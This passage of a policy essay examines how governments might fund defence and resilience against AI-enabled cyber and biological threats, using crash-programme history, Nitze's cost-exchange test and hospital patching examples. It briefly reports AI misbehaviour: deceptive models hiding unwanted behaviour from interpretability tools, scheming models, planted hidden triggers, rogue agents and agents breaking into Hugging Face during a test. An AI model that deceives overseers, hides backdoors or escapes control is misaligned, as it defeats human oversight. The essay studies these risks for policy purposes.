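Synthetic fuel passed on the first two questions but failed on the third, because the users went elsewhere. The effort to cure cancer failed on the second. Even the bomb's success on the third is debatable. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test explosion, so the commenter counts the project as a failure by its original purpose. Another commenter replies that the purpose was to have the bomb before an enemy did, so it succeeded. A programme can hit its target after the threat that justified it has gone, which is a danger with AI because the threat changes every few months.

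### Four goals for defence against AI

The table applies the Congressional Research Service's criteria to four goals that governments might set. The amounts are British except for the £27 million, which comes from the Alignment Project, an internationally backed research fund that the AI Security Institute runs.

| Goal | Public money | Perceived threat | Clarity of goal | Who uses the result | Closest precedent |
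|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair widely used software | £130m for cyber defence | Strong since the PHP flaws | Clear for a named list of programs | Millions of server owners | The bomb for making repairs, energy for installing them |
| Detect new pathogens early | Part of £165m for biosecurity | Strong among officials | Clear once "early" has a number | Mostly public agencies | The bomb |
| Make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions | £27m, partly private | Disputed | Disputed | A few AI companies | Cancer in 1971 |
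| General social resilience | No single budget | Spread over many harms | Several goals, some in conflict | Everyone | Energy |

"Secure the internet" would fail the test, since nobody could say when the work was finished. "Prove that the 500 most used open-source libraries cannot crash on any input up to a stated size" would pass on the first two questions. Anthropic and Theorem have already done something similar for 123 libraries, and each library is a separate job. On the third question, software resembles energy, because the owner of an old server has to choose to install the repaired version. The patch is free, but installing it takes work and may break a website. A better target would therefore cover installation by owners, for example by requiring that 90 per cent of exposed servers run the fixed version within two weeks of its release.

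Early detection of pathogens is the goal most like the bomb, mainly because the state is both the sponsor and the main user. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list both a "Biothreats Radar", which brings reports together, and the use of metagenomics in the National Health Service. Metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory can find a germ it wasn't looking for. The work is also easy to split up. The UK government has separate commitments on a national surveillance network, detectors for use in the field, environmental monitoring and microbial forensics (tracing where a germ came from). AI can help with several parts of this work, including forecasting and finding outbreak hotspots, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

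The goal still needs a number. In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the British government promises that the Lab will "enhance early detection" of new threats, but any improvement would fulfil that promise. A target such as "detect a new respiratory virus in a city of a million people before it has infected 1,000 of them" would be much more useful, because researchers could test a system against simulated or past outbreaks and work out how many samples it needs. Detection stops an outbreak only if somebody acts on the warning.

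Researchers call the third goal in the table alignment, but they disagree on what the word means. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses. An AI system may count as aligned if it reliably does the task its developers or users intend, if its use does not worsen harmful social trends, or if it does not pursue its own aims in ways that could lead it to take control from people. These priorities can conflict. Training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and reduces misinformation, but someone worried about a takeover may object to this training unless other safeguards come with it, because it also makes a scheming model more competent.

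Specifying "its developers' intentions", as the table does, removes some of the ambiguity, but a model could follow those intentions perfectly and still help its developers do harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that many harms will come from large numbers of people and AI systems interacting, so checking each model by itself would miss them. On the third question of the test, then, success would cover only part of the threat. Alignment does well on only one criterion, the user. A handful of companies build the most capable models, so far fewer people would need to be persuaded to adopt a working method than to install a PHP patch, provided the method did not make the models much slower or more expensive.

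General social resilience is the clearest case of an energy-type goal. Sam Altman of OpenAI, quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, called for a "society-wide response" to new biological threats, rapid economic change and the complex social effects of very capable models. These problems need different measures, since a vaccine factory doesn't help people who lose their jobs. The measures can also work against each other, as when a hospital moves its records online to save money and then has no paper system to fall back on during a cyberattack.

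The energy bill of 2009 broke the goal of "energy independence" into seven targets, including a solar plant of at least 300 megawatts producing power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour or less, and alternative cars costing no more than 10 per cent above comparable models. The House of Representatives voted the text down, 256 to 172, but the method was sound. Several targets included a price, which would have made researchers consider the buyer from the start. A resilience programme could likewise set separate targets for hospitals, payments and water supplies. OSRD would be a better model for it than the bomb project because OSRD handled many wartime problems at once.

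### Do safety researchers disagree too much?

The usual objection to a crash programme on alignment is that it would have no definite goal. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* argues that even very large sums would not be enough, because researchers lack a common understanding of the problem, and that 40 of the best scientists with all the money they wanted probably could not solve it in a few years. In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) calls for a crash research project on threats from AI but also admits that "we can't even define what alignment would mean".

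Surveys of the field support the objection, though none is very strong evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews, found more opposition to standard views than the interviewer had expected, including to the view that the main danger is a takeover by misaligned AI. In polls reported in CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84 per cent of online respondents agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine a model's internal workings. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split, but CaML concedes that it leaned heavily towards people who study suffering and animal welfare, so it is a poor sample of the field. If the online majority is right, putting most of a programme's money into those tools would be a serious mistake.

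A large research programme can begin small, as the atomic bomb project did. Its first US government grant, in 1940, was $6,000 for experiments with uranium and graphite, and large-scale construction began only after physicists had narrowed down what to build. Britain's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If its first 60 grantees shared the whole fund equally, each would receive £450,000, enough for a small team to find out whether an idea deserves more funding.

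Another reply is that people who disagree about the whole problem may agree about parts of it. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, sent 515 researchers a list of 105 research areas and asked them to rate the importance and tractability of the ones they knew. An area counted as important if solving it would greatly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion, and as tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Of the 53 people who replied, 52 rated at least one area highly on both measures.

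These results are less encouraging than they sound, because the survey mostly went to people who had published in these areas. It largely shows that specialists believe in their own specialities. Only three or four people rated some of the highest-placed areas. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous abilities. A government that funded those tests would learn how dangerous a model was, which is valuable, but would still need a way to make the model safe.

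The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is more helpful on scale. It identified eight areas that respondents thought important but too big to tackle with $10 million. Some were security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's files and checking the supply chain for its hardware and software. Others concerned understanding how models reason and extracting the knowledge they contain. The security work looks ready for a larger programme, because engineers have solved similar problems elsewhere and can say what remains to be done. Understanding how models reason is closer to cancer biology in 1971, and money for it should probably go to many competing approaches until one proves better.

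A research programme can also draw a testable goal from a disputed one. In IFP's proposed contest over hidden triggers in AI models, for example, the team that plants a trigger knows whether the other team has found it, so two researchers with opposite views about an AI takeover could both accept the score. A high score would deal with one real threat, but it would not prove that a model had no harmful aims, since nobody plants those deliberately.

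*Industrializing a small field*, a forum post of August 2026, takes a more impatient view of the same history. It points out that official apathy held up the early bomb work, and argues that AI safety must quickly turn from a community into an industry. Delay does real harm when models improve this fast, but so does growing too early. Researchers will describe almost anything as alignment if that is where the grants are, and officials who cannot tell the good projects from the bad may fund whoever is most confident.

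Promising a solution also carries a political risk. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) argues that talk of "solving" alignment treats it as a mainly technical problem with a yes-or-no answer, and that this may encourage companies and governments to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. A minister who announces a crash programme will be tempted to treat the announcement as progress. It would be more honest to fund the research without setting a completion date, and to base decisions about releasing a model on what people can show about that model at the time.

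## Telling defensive technology from offensive

A programme can meet a clear goal and still help attackers more than defenders. For example, a tool that finds flaws in hospital software works equally well for the hospital's security staff and for a gang that wants to hold the hospital's records to ransom.

Defensive technology lowers the chance or the damage of an attack more than it helps attackers. Its maker's intentions don't determine whether a technology is defensive. Sandberg recounts in *Differential Technology Development* that Hiram Maxim claimed his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no use for the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later drew on it to design the stealth bomber.

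Some effects are easier to foresee. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than ordinary weapons, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg thinks prediction also works fairly well when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. The effects of AI models that find software flaws are harder to predict, because these models spread quickly and have many uses.

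### Three strategies with similar names

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, propose that funders and regulators influence the order in which technologies arrive. They would delay or stop technologies that raise a particular risk and bring forward those that reduce it. The term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Nielsen (2024). Sandberg, one of the co-authors, divides risk-reducing technologies into three kinds:

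- **Safety technology** changes the dangerous thing itself. Coded locks on nuclear weapons make unauthorised use harder, although the US military resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.
- **Defensive technology** leaves the dangerous thing as it is but reduces the harm, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- **Substitute technology** provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

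One of Sandberg's clearest examples is encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Engineers can foresee the threat, the new encryption counters it directly, and the task is to install it before powerful quantum computers exist.

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political condition. He calls for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to central authorities. Examples include filtered indoor air, pocket devices that detect viruses, and vaccine recipes that any modern medical facility could follow. People could use these without trusting a government, which matters to Buterin because governments can cause disasters too.

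AI safety researchers objected that AI might overtake people within a few years, too soon for anyone to build all these defences. Buterin, a leading advocate of accelerating defence, found this the most convincing criticism. In response, he proposed making people legally liable for harm done with AI, including the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to slow AI down by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

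Differential access concerns who can use an AI model, whereas the other two strategies mostly concern which technologies people develop. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) defines it as shaping access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon developed the idea at the think tank IAPS, whose *Asymmetry by Design* describes three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the riskiest to everyone except selected defenders. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 as managed access, letting a small group of organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in their own code.

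Restricting access also has drawbacks for defenders. Jaya Baloo, a security executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, argues that it can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Its benefits are also temporary, since open-weight models usually trail the best models by about eight months, according to Ee and Kraprayoon.

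The three strategies can lead to different judgements of the same programme. Suppose a government trained a model to find software flaws and shared it with 50 large companies. Ee and Kraprayoon would probably approve of the restricted access but ask how small hospitals would benefit. Sandbrink and colleagues would ask whether the flaws would be fixed before attackers had a similar model. Buterin might object to a government and 50 companies controlling the model, even if it protected people.

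### The cost-exchange test

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. In an example from The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, the invented country of Countryland must spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace must spend to prevent it, so the ratio is 3:1 and favours defence. That ratio applies only to that attack. The ratio for seizing all of Nationplace might be 1:1, because a small population would have to defend more ground.

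When either side might attack first, the ratio of attack cost to defence cost matters for both sides. Suppose Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend on defending itself, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying this by the 3:1 ratio for attacks on Nationplace gives 1/2. Because the result is below one, both countries have some reason to attack first, even though Nationplace is very easy to defend. Both ratios matter for two rival states with AI-enabled cyber forces, but only one matters for a hospital facing a criminal gang, because the hospital is never going to attack.

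The cost-exchange test asks what happens when the attacker responds. A defence fails if the attacker can overcome it for less than the defender must spend to restore the protection. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this a condition for missile defence in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985. The speech, whose date and title the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, was called "On the Road to a More Stable Peace". Nitze set three criteria:

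1. The defence must be effective, meaning that it works.
2. It must be survivable, meaning that it can withstand an attack on the defence itself.
3. It must be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defence costs less than adding the weapons needed to beat it.

The second criterion matters because a fragile defence can invite an attack. Time reported Nitze as saying that vulnerable defences would be "tempting targets".

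Invented figures can illustrate the third criterion. Suppose an extra warhead costs the attacker $10 million, and the defender needs two interceptors at $4 million each to stop it. The defence passes because it costs $8 million, less than the warhead. Now suppose the attacker adds nine decoys at $100,000 each, and the defender can't tell them from the warhead. The attacker pays $10.9 million, but the defender has to fire two interceptors at each of the ten objects, which costs $80 million. The defence now fails, although its interceptors work as well as before. If a cheap sensor could pick out the warhead, the defence would pass again.

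The marginal test leaves out fixed costs such as satellites, because the defender has already paid for them by the time the attacker decides whether to build one more warhead. But someone deciding whether to start the programme has to count them. If the defence also needs $20 billion of satellites and faces 1,000 warheads, the satellites add $20 million to the defender's cost per warhead, bringing it to $28 million.

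The test also does not account for the value of what the defence protects. It would be reasonable to spend $80 million to save a city from an attack that costs $10.9 million to mount. But the attacker could repeat the attack until the defender runs out of money, which is a serious worry if the attacker is a superpower and much less so if it is a small gang.

### Radar, SAGE and the Strategic Defense Initiative

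British radar did well on all three criteria. A committee under the chemist Henry Tizard began looking for ways to stop bombers in January 1935. On 26 February, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that an aircraft about eight miles away could be detected by the BBC radio signal it reflected. By December the Treasury had approved £60,000 for five coastal stations. About 20 stations were working when war began in September 1939.

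With radar, the Royal Air Force did not have to keep fighters in the air all day waiting for an attack. Telephone lines carried the stations' reports to control rooms, which sent fighters up when a raid was coming. Tracking a large raid cost about the same as tracking a small one, so Germany could not make the warning system unaffordable by sending more bombers. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed several stations, but the open steel masts were hard to knock down, most stations were soon working again, and the attackers moved on to other targets. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain in September.

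Radar's success had limits. Fighters still struggled to find bombers at night, and German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians over the following months. Radar was later used for attack as well. From 1943, British bombers carried a radar set called H2S that helped them find German cities through cloud and darkness.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States built a much more ambitious system called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Its networked computers combined radar reports and guided fighters and missiles towards enemy bombers. The first centre opened in 1958, and the network was largely complete by the early 1960s. Most estimates of its cost are between $8 billion and $12 billion in 1960s money.

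However, the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the first centre opened. SAGE could not stop missiles, and most of its centres stood above ground, where missiles could destroy them. It remained in service until 1983 and may have discouraged a bomber attack, but it never faced one, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Its most certain benefit was to computing, since airline booking and other systems built on its technology. SAGE shows that a cost-exchange test has to include the attacker's cheapest alternative, because comparing the cost of stopping one more bomber with the cost of building one would have left out missiles.

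President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983, a research programme on ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight, using lasers, particle beams and interceptors based in space or on the ground. A 1985 projection put its cost at about $26 billion over the first six years (Nautilus Institute, 2012).

Reagan adopted two of Nitze's criteria as policy in *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a secret White House directive of May 1985. He wrote that the United States would want a defence only if it was survivable and cost-effective at the margin. The directive calls the second criterion "much more than an economic argument", because a defence that is cheap to overwhelm encourages the other side to build more missiles. Soviet negotiators were already saying that they would have to build more if SDI went ahead.

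The two sides disagreed about the costs. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics assumed. It also cited a Soviet claim that a highly efficient set of countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 per cent as much as the system. The think tank and the Soviet source each had an obvious interest in the conclusion they reached, and neither could estimate the cost of a defence that nobody had designed.

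By January 1987 the Pentagon had a design for early deployment, with 210 satellites carrying ten interceptors each and up to 1,000 more interceptors on the ground. It roughly estimated the cost at $32 billion to $60 billion up to 2001. *SDI Briefing*, a memo by the White House staff members Tobey and Steiner, described how the Pentagon also tried to replace the criteria for deployment. Almost any deployment would qualify under the Pentagon's draft, which required only that it be part of a larger system to which later phases could be added.

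Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reasonably concerned that the fixed costs of a first deployment would make any plan look bad in a comparison of one interceptor with one warhead. The staff had already agreed to remove specific cost comparisons from the guidance, but they thought dropping the cost criterion would do severe political damage. They were more worried about survivability. The Pentagon's half-page answer on that point did not consider that the Soviet Union could aim ordinary ballistic missiles at the satellites. The criteria remained, and Reagan later listed all three again in *National Security Decision Directive 261*.

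By 1993, SDI had cost about $30 billion and deployed no defence against missiles. The Clinton administration ended it that year and moved the remaining work to a new organisation. Some supporters blamed Nitze. The retired general Daniel Graham claims in *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, that Nitze's criteria were meant to kill SDI. General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze, replied that they were meant to kill only a hasty deployment of something nobody knew would work. Michael Krepon argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) that the ambitious defences SDI's supporters wanted could not meet the criteria.

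Burns has the better argument. Nitze had said that the United States would not deploy technologies that failed the test, and a good defence would have passed it. A programme against AI-enabled attacks should likewise set its test before it spends most of its money, because its managers will have strong reasons to relax the test later.

### AI tools that find software flaws

An AI model that searches code for flaws can help either attackers or defenders. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that it will help defenders if they can repair flaws quickly, and attackers if repairs continue at human speed.

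A server is in danger from the day an attacker has a working attack until the day its owner installs the patch. The attacker can develop one by finding the flaw independently or by studying the patch after its release, whichever comes first. The figures in the table below are invented, and day 0 is the day both sides start looking for the flaw.

| Situation | Defender finds flaw | Patch released | Attacker ready | Owner installs patch | Days in danger |
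|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 260 | 290 | 280 | 0 |
| Both sides have AI, patching no faster | 20 | 80 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Defenders get the best AI 240 days early | 20 | 80 | 81 | 100 | 19 |
| Both sides have AI, much faster patching | 20 | 25 | 26 | 28 | 2 |

Without AI, the attacker would take until day 300 to find the flaw without the patch. Working backwards from the patch takes only 30 days, so the attacker is ready on day 290, ten days after the owner is safe. If the same AI tool makes both sides ten times faster at finding the flaw, the defender still finds it first, on day 20, but takes another 60 days to write and test the patch. The attacker finds the flaw on day 30 and has 70 days to use it against a server that would have been safe without AI.

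A head start of eight months cuts the period of danger to 19 days. Some danger remains because the example assumes the attacker can still use an older model to work backwards from the patch in a day. Faster patching does better than the head start, even though both sides then have the best AI.

These results assume that owners install patches within 20 days. An owner who takes 491 days, the average for critical updates at American hospitals, would be in danger for more than 450 days in every row of the table.

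Speeding up repairs is hard because a bad patch can do serious damage itself. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024, and say AI has so far made finding flaws much easier than repairing them. An attacker can also try one method on thousands of weak targets, but the forum post *The dual use gap* points out that a defence has to work in each organisation's own mixture of old programs, phones and laptops.

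Defenders do have one large advantage, because they can search software for flaws before releasing it. A flaw removed before release needs no patch, and no attacker can use it. CSIS describes AI agents that find and correct weaknesses in code as programmers write it. Such checks may become essential, because some experts think AI-written code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 per cent of the time. In mid-2026, CSIS found that the best results from AI-enabled defence still came mostly from pilots and controlled settings, so its effect across a whole economy remains uncertain.

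A public programme can also choose tools that are less useful to attackers. Ee and Kraprayoon list automated patching, inventories of an organisation's equipment, and software that sorts security alerts. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes models that learn a power grid's normal activity and raise an alarm when something changes. An inventory of one hospital's computers is of little use to criminals unless they steal it. The alarm system favours defenders less, because an attacker with a copy could practise avoiding it, and CSIS warns that attackers can feed such systems misleading data.

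### Biological research

Research on dangerous pathogens can start a similar race, but a countermeasure takes much longer to produce than a software patch. Discovering how a pathogen could become more dangerous makes nobody safer until people receive a countermeasure.

The value of such research therefore depends heavily on whether attackers would have made the discovery anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance that an attacker will discover a certain pathogen and use it to kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 20,000. A research programme develops a vaccine that would halve the deaths from an attack, but an accident, theft or publication could give the knowledge to an attacker, which raises the chance of an attack to 5 per cent. Expected deaths rise to 25,000 (5 per cent of 500,000), so the programme does harm even though its vaccine works.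 The programme would reduce expected deaths if better security kept the chance of an attack below 4 per cent. At 3 per cent, for example, expected deaths would fall to 15,000.

Much useful work avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to create a more dangerous pathogen. Filtering indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Sandberg wants research to extend this screening beyond lists of known pathogens, and also favours vaccines that would work against a whole class of pathogens. A public programme should usually fund these defences before it funds work that makes pathogens more transmissible.

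Even a good defence can help an attacker in unusual cases. The Course Correct imagines a third country, Stateground, that has biological weapons but is afraid to use them because the disease might spread back across the border. Countryland's border walls remove that fear. A vaccine held by only one government could have the same effect, since that government could protect its own people before attacking. Sharing the vaccine widely would remove most of this advantage.

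### Can a defence programme arm attackers?

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, propose four defensive missions for the United States and its allies:

1. Assess threats, including surprises from hostile states and the loss of control over an AI system.
2. Create countermeasures.
3. Work out what preparations society needs, and pay for them.
4. Cope with uncertainty about how the technology will develop.

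The first two missions can require dangerous work. Zelikow and colleagues point out that vaccine designers often have to handle, and sometimes develop, the pathogens they want to stop, which is why this work takes place in expensive high-security laboratories. Similarly, they expect countermeasures against dangerous AI to require advanced AI. Preparing society carries much less of this risk, since a hospital that keeps paper records for emergencies does not help attackers.

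Critics can point to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of how well models could attack software. Such tests are a standard way of assessing the threat. Buterin mentions the possibility that government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though its origin remains disputed.

The usual reply is that attackers will get the capability anyway, so defenders should understand it first. Sandberg's history of technology bans gives this some support. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, and to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight. AI tools for finding software flaws would be hard to ban because anyone can copy an open-weight model. The reply is therefore convincing for these tools, and a government that refused to search its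 own software would mostly be leaving the flaws for others to find.

The reply is much weaker for a new way of making a pathogen more dangerous, which attackers might never have discovered. Sandberg also describes the "unilateralist's curse". If many well-meaning groups each decide separately whether to do something harmful, one of them will probably misjudge the danger and go ahead. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A public programme could reduce this danger by making laboratories share their assessments and requiring joint approval before any starts the riskiest work.

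Zelikow and colleagues accept that the work is dangerous but think it can go ahead with suitable safeguards. That seems right for threats that attackers are already close to producing, if somebody outside the programme can check the safeguards and decide which findings to disclose. Their argument is not enough to justify creating a new threat in order to study it.

The Course Correct makes the broader criticism that enthusiasm for defensive technology distracts governments from diplomacy, alliances and the investigation of actual threats. This criticism is reasonable when the attacker is a rival state, which can answer a new defence with a new weapon, as the Soviet Union could have answered SDI. It applies less to criminals who hold hospitals to ransom, because no treaty binds them and many would give up on a target that had become too expensive to attack.

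## What resilience means and how to measure it

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from a harm that it did not prevent. It is needed because attacks will sometimes succeed even against a well-defended hospital. Police can prevent a ransomware attack by arresting the gang before it strikes, and a software patch can block the attack by keeping the gang out. Paper copies of drug charts provide resilience because they let nurses keep giving the right medicines after the gang has locked the computers.

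### From a new capability to a cancelled operation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI system to serious harm into five steps. An AI-assisted attack on a hospital might go through them like this:

| Step | At the hospital | Type of intervention | Possible public investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in medical software | Changing the capability | Tests of new models before release |
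| Diffusion | Anyone can download a model with the same ability | Changing who has the capability | Early access for defenders |
| Use | A gang directs the model at a hospital | Avoidance | Police work across borders |
| Initial harm | The gang gets in and locks the patient records | Defence | Finding and patching flaws |
| Impact | Surgeons cancel operations and ambulances go elsewhere | Remedy | Offline backups, spare equipment and practice at working on paper |

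Bernardi and colleagues call the last three types of intervention adaptation, because they reduce the harm from a capability that is already in circulation. They compare adaptation to preparing for global warming instead of cutting emissions. The OECD estimates that such preparation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. Bernardi and colleagues think work on the most advanced AI has concentrated on the first two steps, which become harder to control as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

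They also use "resilience" more broadly, for a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work. By that definition, a patching programme builds resilience too. The narrower meaning is more useful for setting budgets, because a government could otherwise spend all its resilience money on keeping attackers out and have no plan for when one gets in.

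Britain's 2026 Budget funded more than one step, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The £70 million centre for finding software vulnerabilities belongs to defence. A new £40 million National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, is closer to remedy, although investigators can't restore a service that has shut down, such as an emergency department.

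To see how the steps combine, suppose a hospital faces ten serious attempts a year, a fifth of them succeed, and the hospital loses ten days of normal service to each success. It then loses 20 days a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate or the days lost per success would cut the loss to ten days, and halving all three would cut it to two and a half.

The government should therefore pay for whichever halving is cheapest, though the three are not quite interchangeable. A patch stops only attacks that use one flaw, while a hospital ward that can work on paper can also cope with a flood or a faulty software update. But a backup can't make stolen medical records private again.

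### The adaptation buffer

Defences and backups take time to build. The adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposed making the most of this period instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

Toner argues that governments can monitor the most advanced models by concentrating on a few enormous data centres, because building the best model keeps getting more expensive. But to stop novices from hacking a power grid, they have to control a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly. Toner thinks a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Controls would therefore have to reach more and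 more people while becoming less effective.

Nuclear weapons are different because they depend on enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes as a physical bottleneck. Even so, controlling their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

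The length of the buffer depends on how soon somebody recognises that a capability is coming and how quickly cheap or open versions follow. Toner would count the buffer from a clear forecast, which may come before any full demonstration, and so values trials that measure how much a model helps people do dangerous biology. Companies can delay cheap or open versions a little by keeping new models private, which Toner supports.

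Open-weight models trail the best models by an estimated eight months, while American hospitals take about 16 months on average to install a critical update. A hospital that starts work on the first day of that eight-month buffer will still be exposed for eight months after it ends. If a rule delays the spread of the capability by another four months, the exposure falls to four months. But a hospital that waits for the first attacks before starting will be exposed for the full 16 months, whether the buffer lasted eight months or twelve.

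The PHP case also had a small buffer, the 81 days of secrecy that PHP's developers used to prepare a patch. The servers' owners could not prepare for these specific flaws because they didn't know about them, but they could have prepared for flaws in general by moving off the outdated version that most of them ran.

Toner's suggestions for the buffer include training infrastructure operators, building cyber defence tools with the best available models, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biological threats, they include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers these suggestions as a sketch. Some, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't involve AI.

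The buffer could also vanish if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, because there would be no period of private use to protect anyone. Toner does not expect adaptation to work well if several new threats arrive at once, and is even less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

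### Attempts at a research agenda

Ministers cannot fund "resilience" without a list of things to study or build, and several organisations have tried to write one.

AISI has a Societal Resilience team, which started with four risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid
- emotional dependence on AI companions
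- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents react to one another

For each, the team wants to map where people use AI, find out who is most vulnerable, build systems to monitor the risk, and test possible solutions. Much of this is social science. For example, researchers can't tell how well a grid would cope without its AI tools until they know which control rooms use them, including those where staff do so without permission.

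The AI Security Institute (AISI) also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for research on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI across society rather than the abilities of a single model. According to its *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 teams applied, over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel assessed those before AISI chose the winners. The funded projects include a Health and Safety Executive project on AI in high-hazard industries, a project on overseeing language models in clinics, and an Alan Turing Institute study of how AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder during a security incident.

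Twenty grants at the maximum would cost £4 million, which is modest for a subject this broad. Judging by their titles, most of the projects are about making AI safer to use. Only two seem to deal mainly with what happens during or after an incident: the disinformation study and a University of Nottingham project on how to investigate AI failures and learn from them. The work may well be useful, but very little of it would help a hospital reopen after an incident. AISI's later Challenge Fund is a £5 million programme with the same limit per grant, and its subjects include protecting critical systems from failure.

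The AI Resilience website has a "tech tree", a chart of which technologies have to come before others. Nora Ammann, a programme director at ARIA, a British government research agency, is looking for researchers to extend parts of the tree and turn its general argument into detailed proposals. Funders could then start to ask what each item would cost and who would use it.

The largest sums come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba names four areas: biological threats, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, over 20 times the maximum possible total of AISI's 20 grants. It also plans to spend a combined $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the coming years. OpenAI itself committed a further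 $1 billion in September 2026 to help defend essential American services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

Zaremba compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code. The comparison is helpful because a circuit breaker works whatever caused the fault. But the Foundation's list stretches the meaning of "resilience" by including work to make models truthful and obedient. That work is valuable, yet it changes the model and does little for a society whose safeguards have already failed. A body tied to an AI company also has an obvious conflict of interest when it decides which of AI's harms deserve study, which is one reason for governments to fund some of this research themselves.

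### The Year 2000 problem

The year 2000 bug prompted the largest resilience effort so far against a computer fault, and in the end almost nothing happened. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so 1998 became 98. This meant that on 1 January 2000 their programs might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate payrolls, bills and loans, or stop. Some people also feared that the chips inside lifts, power stations and medical devices would fail.

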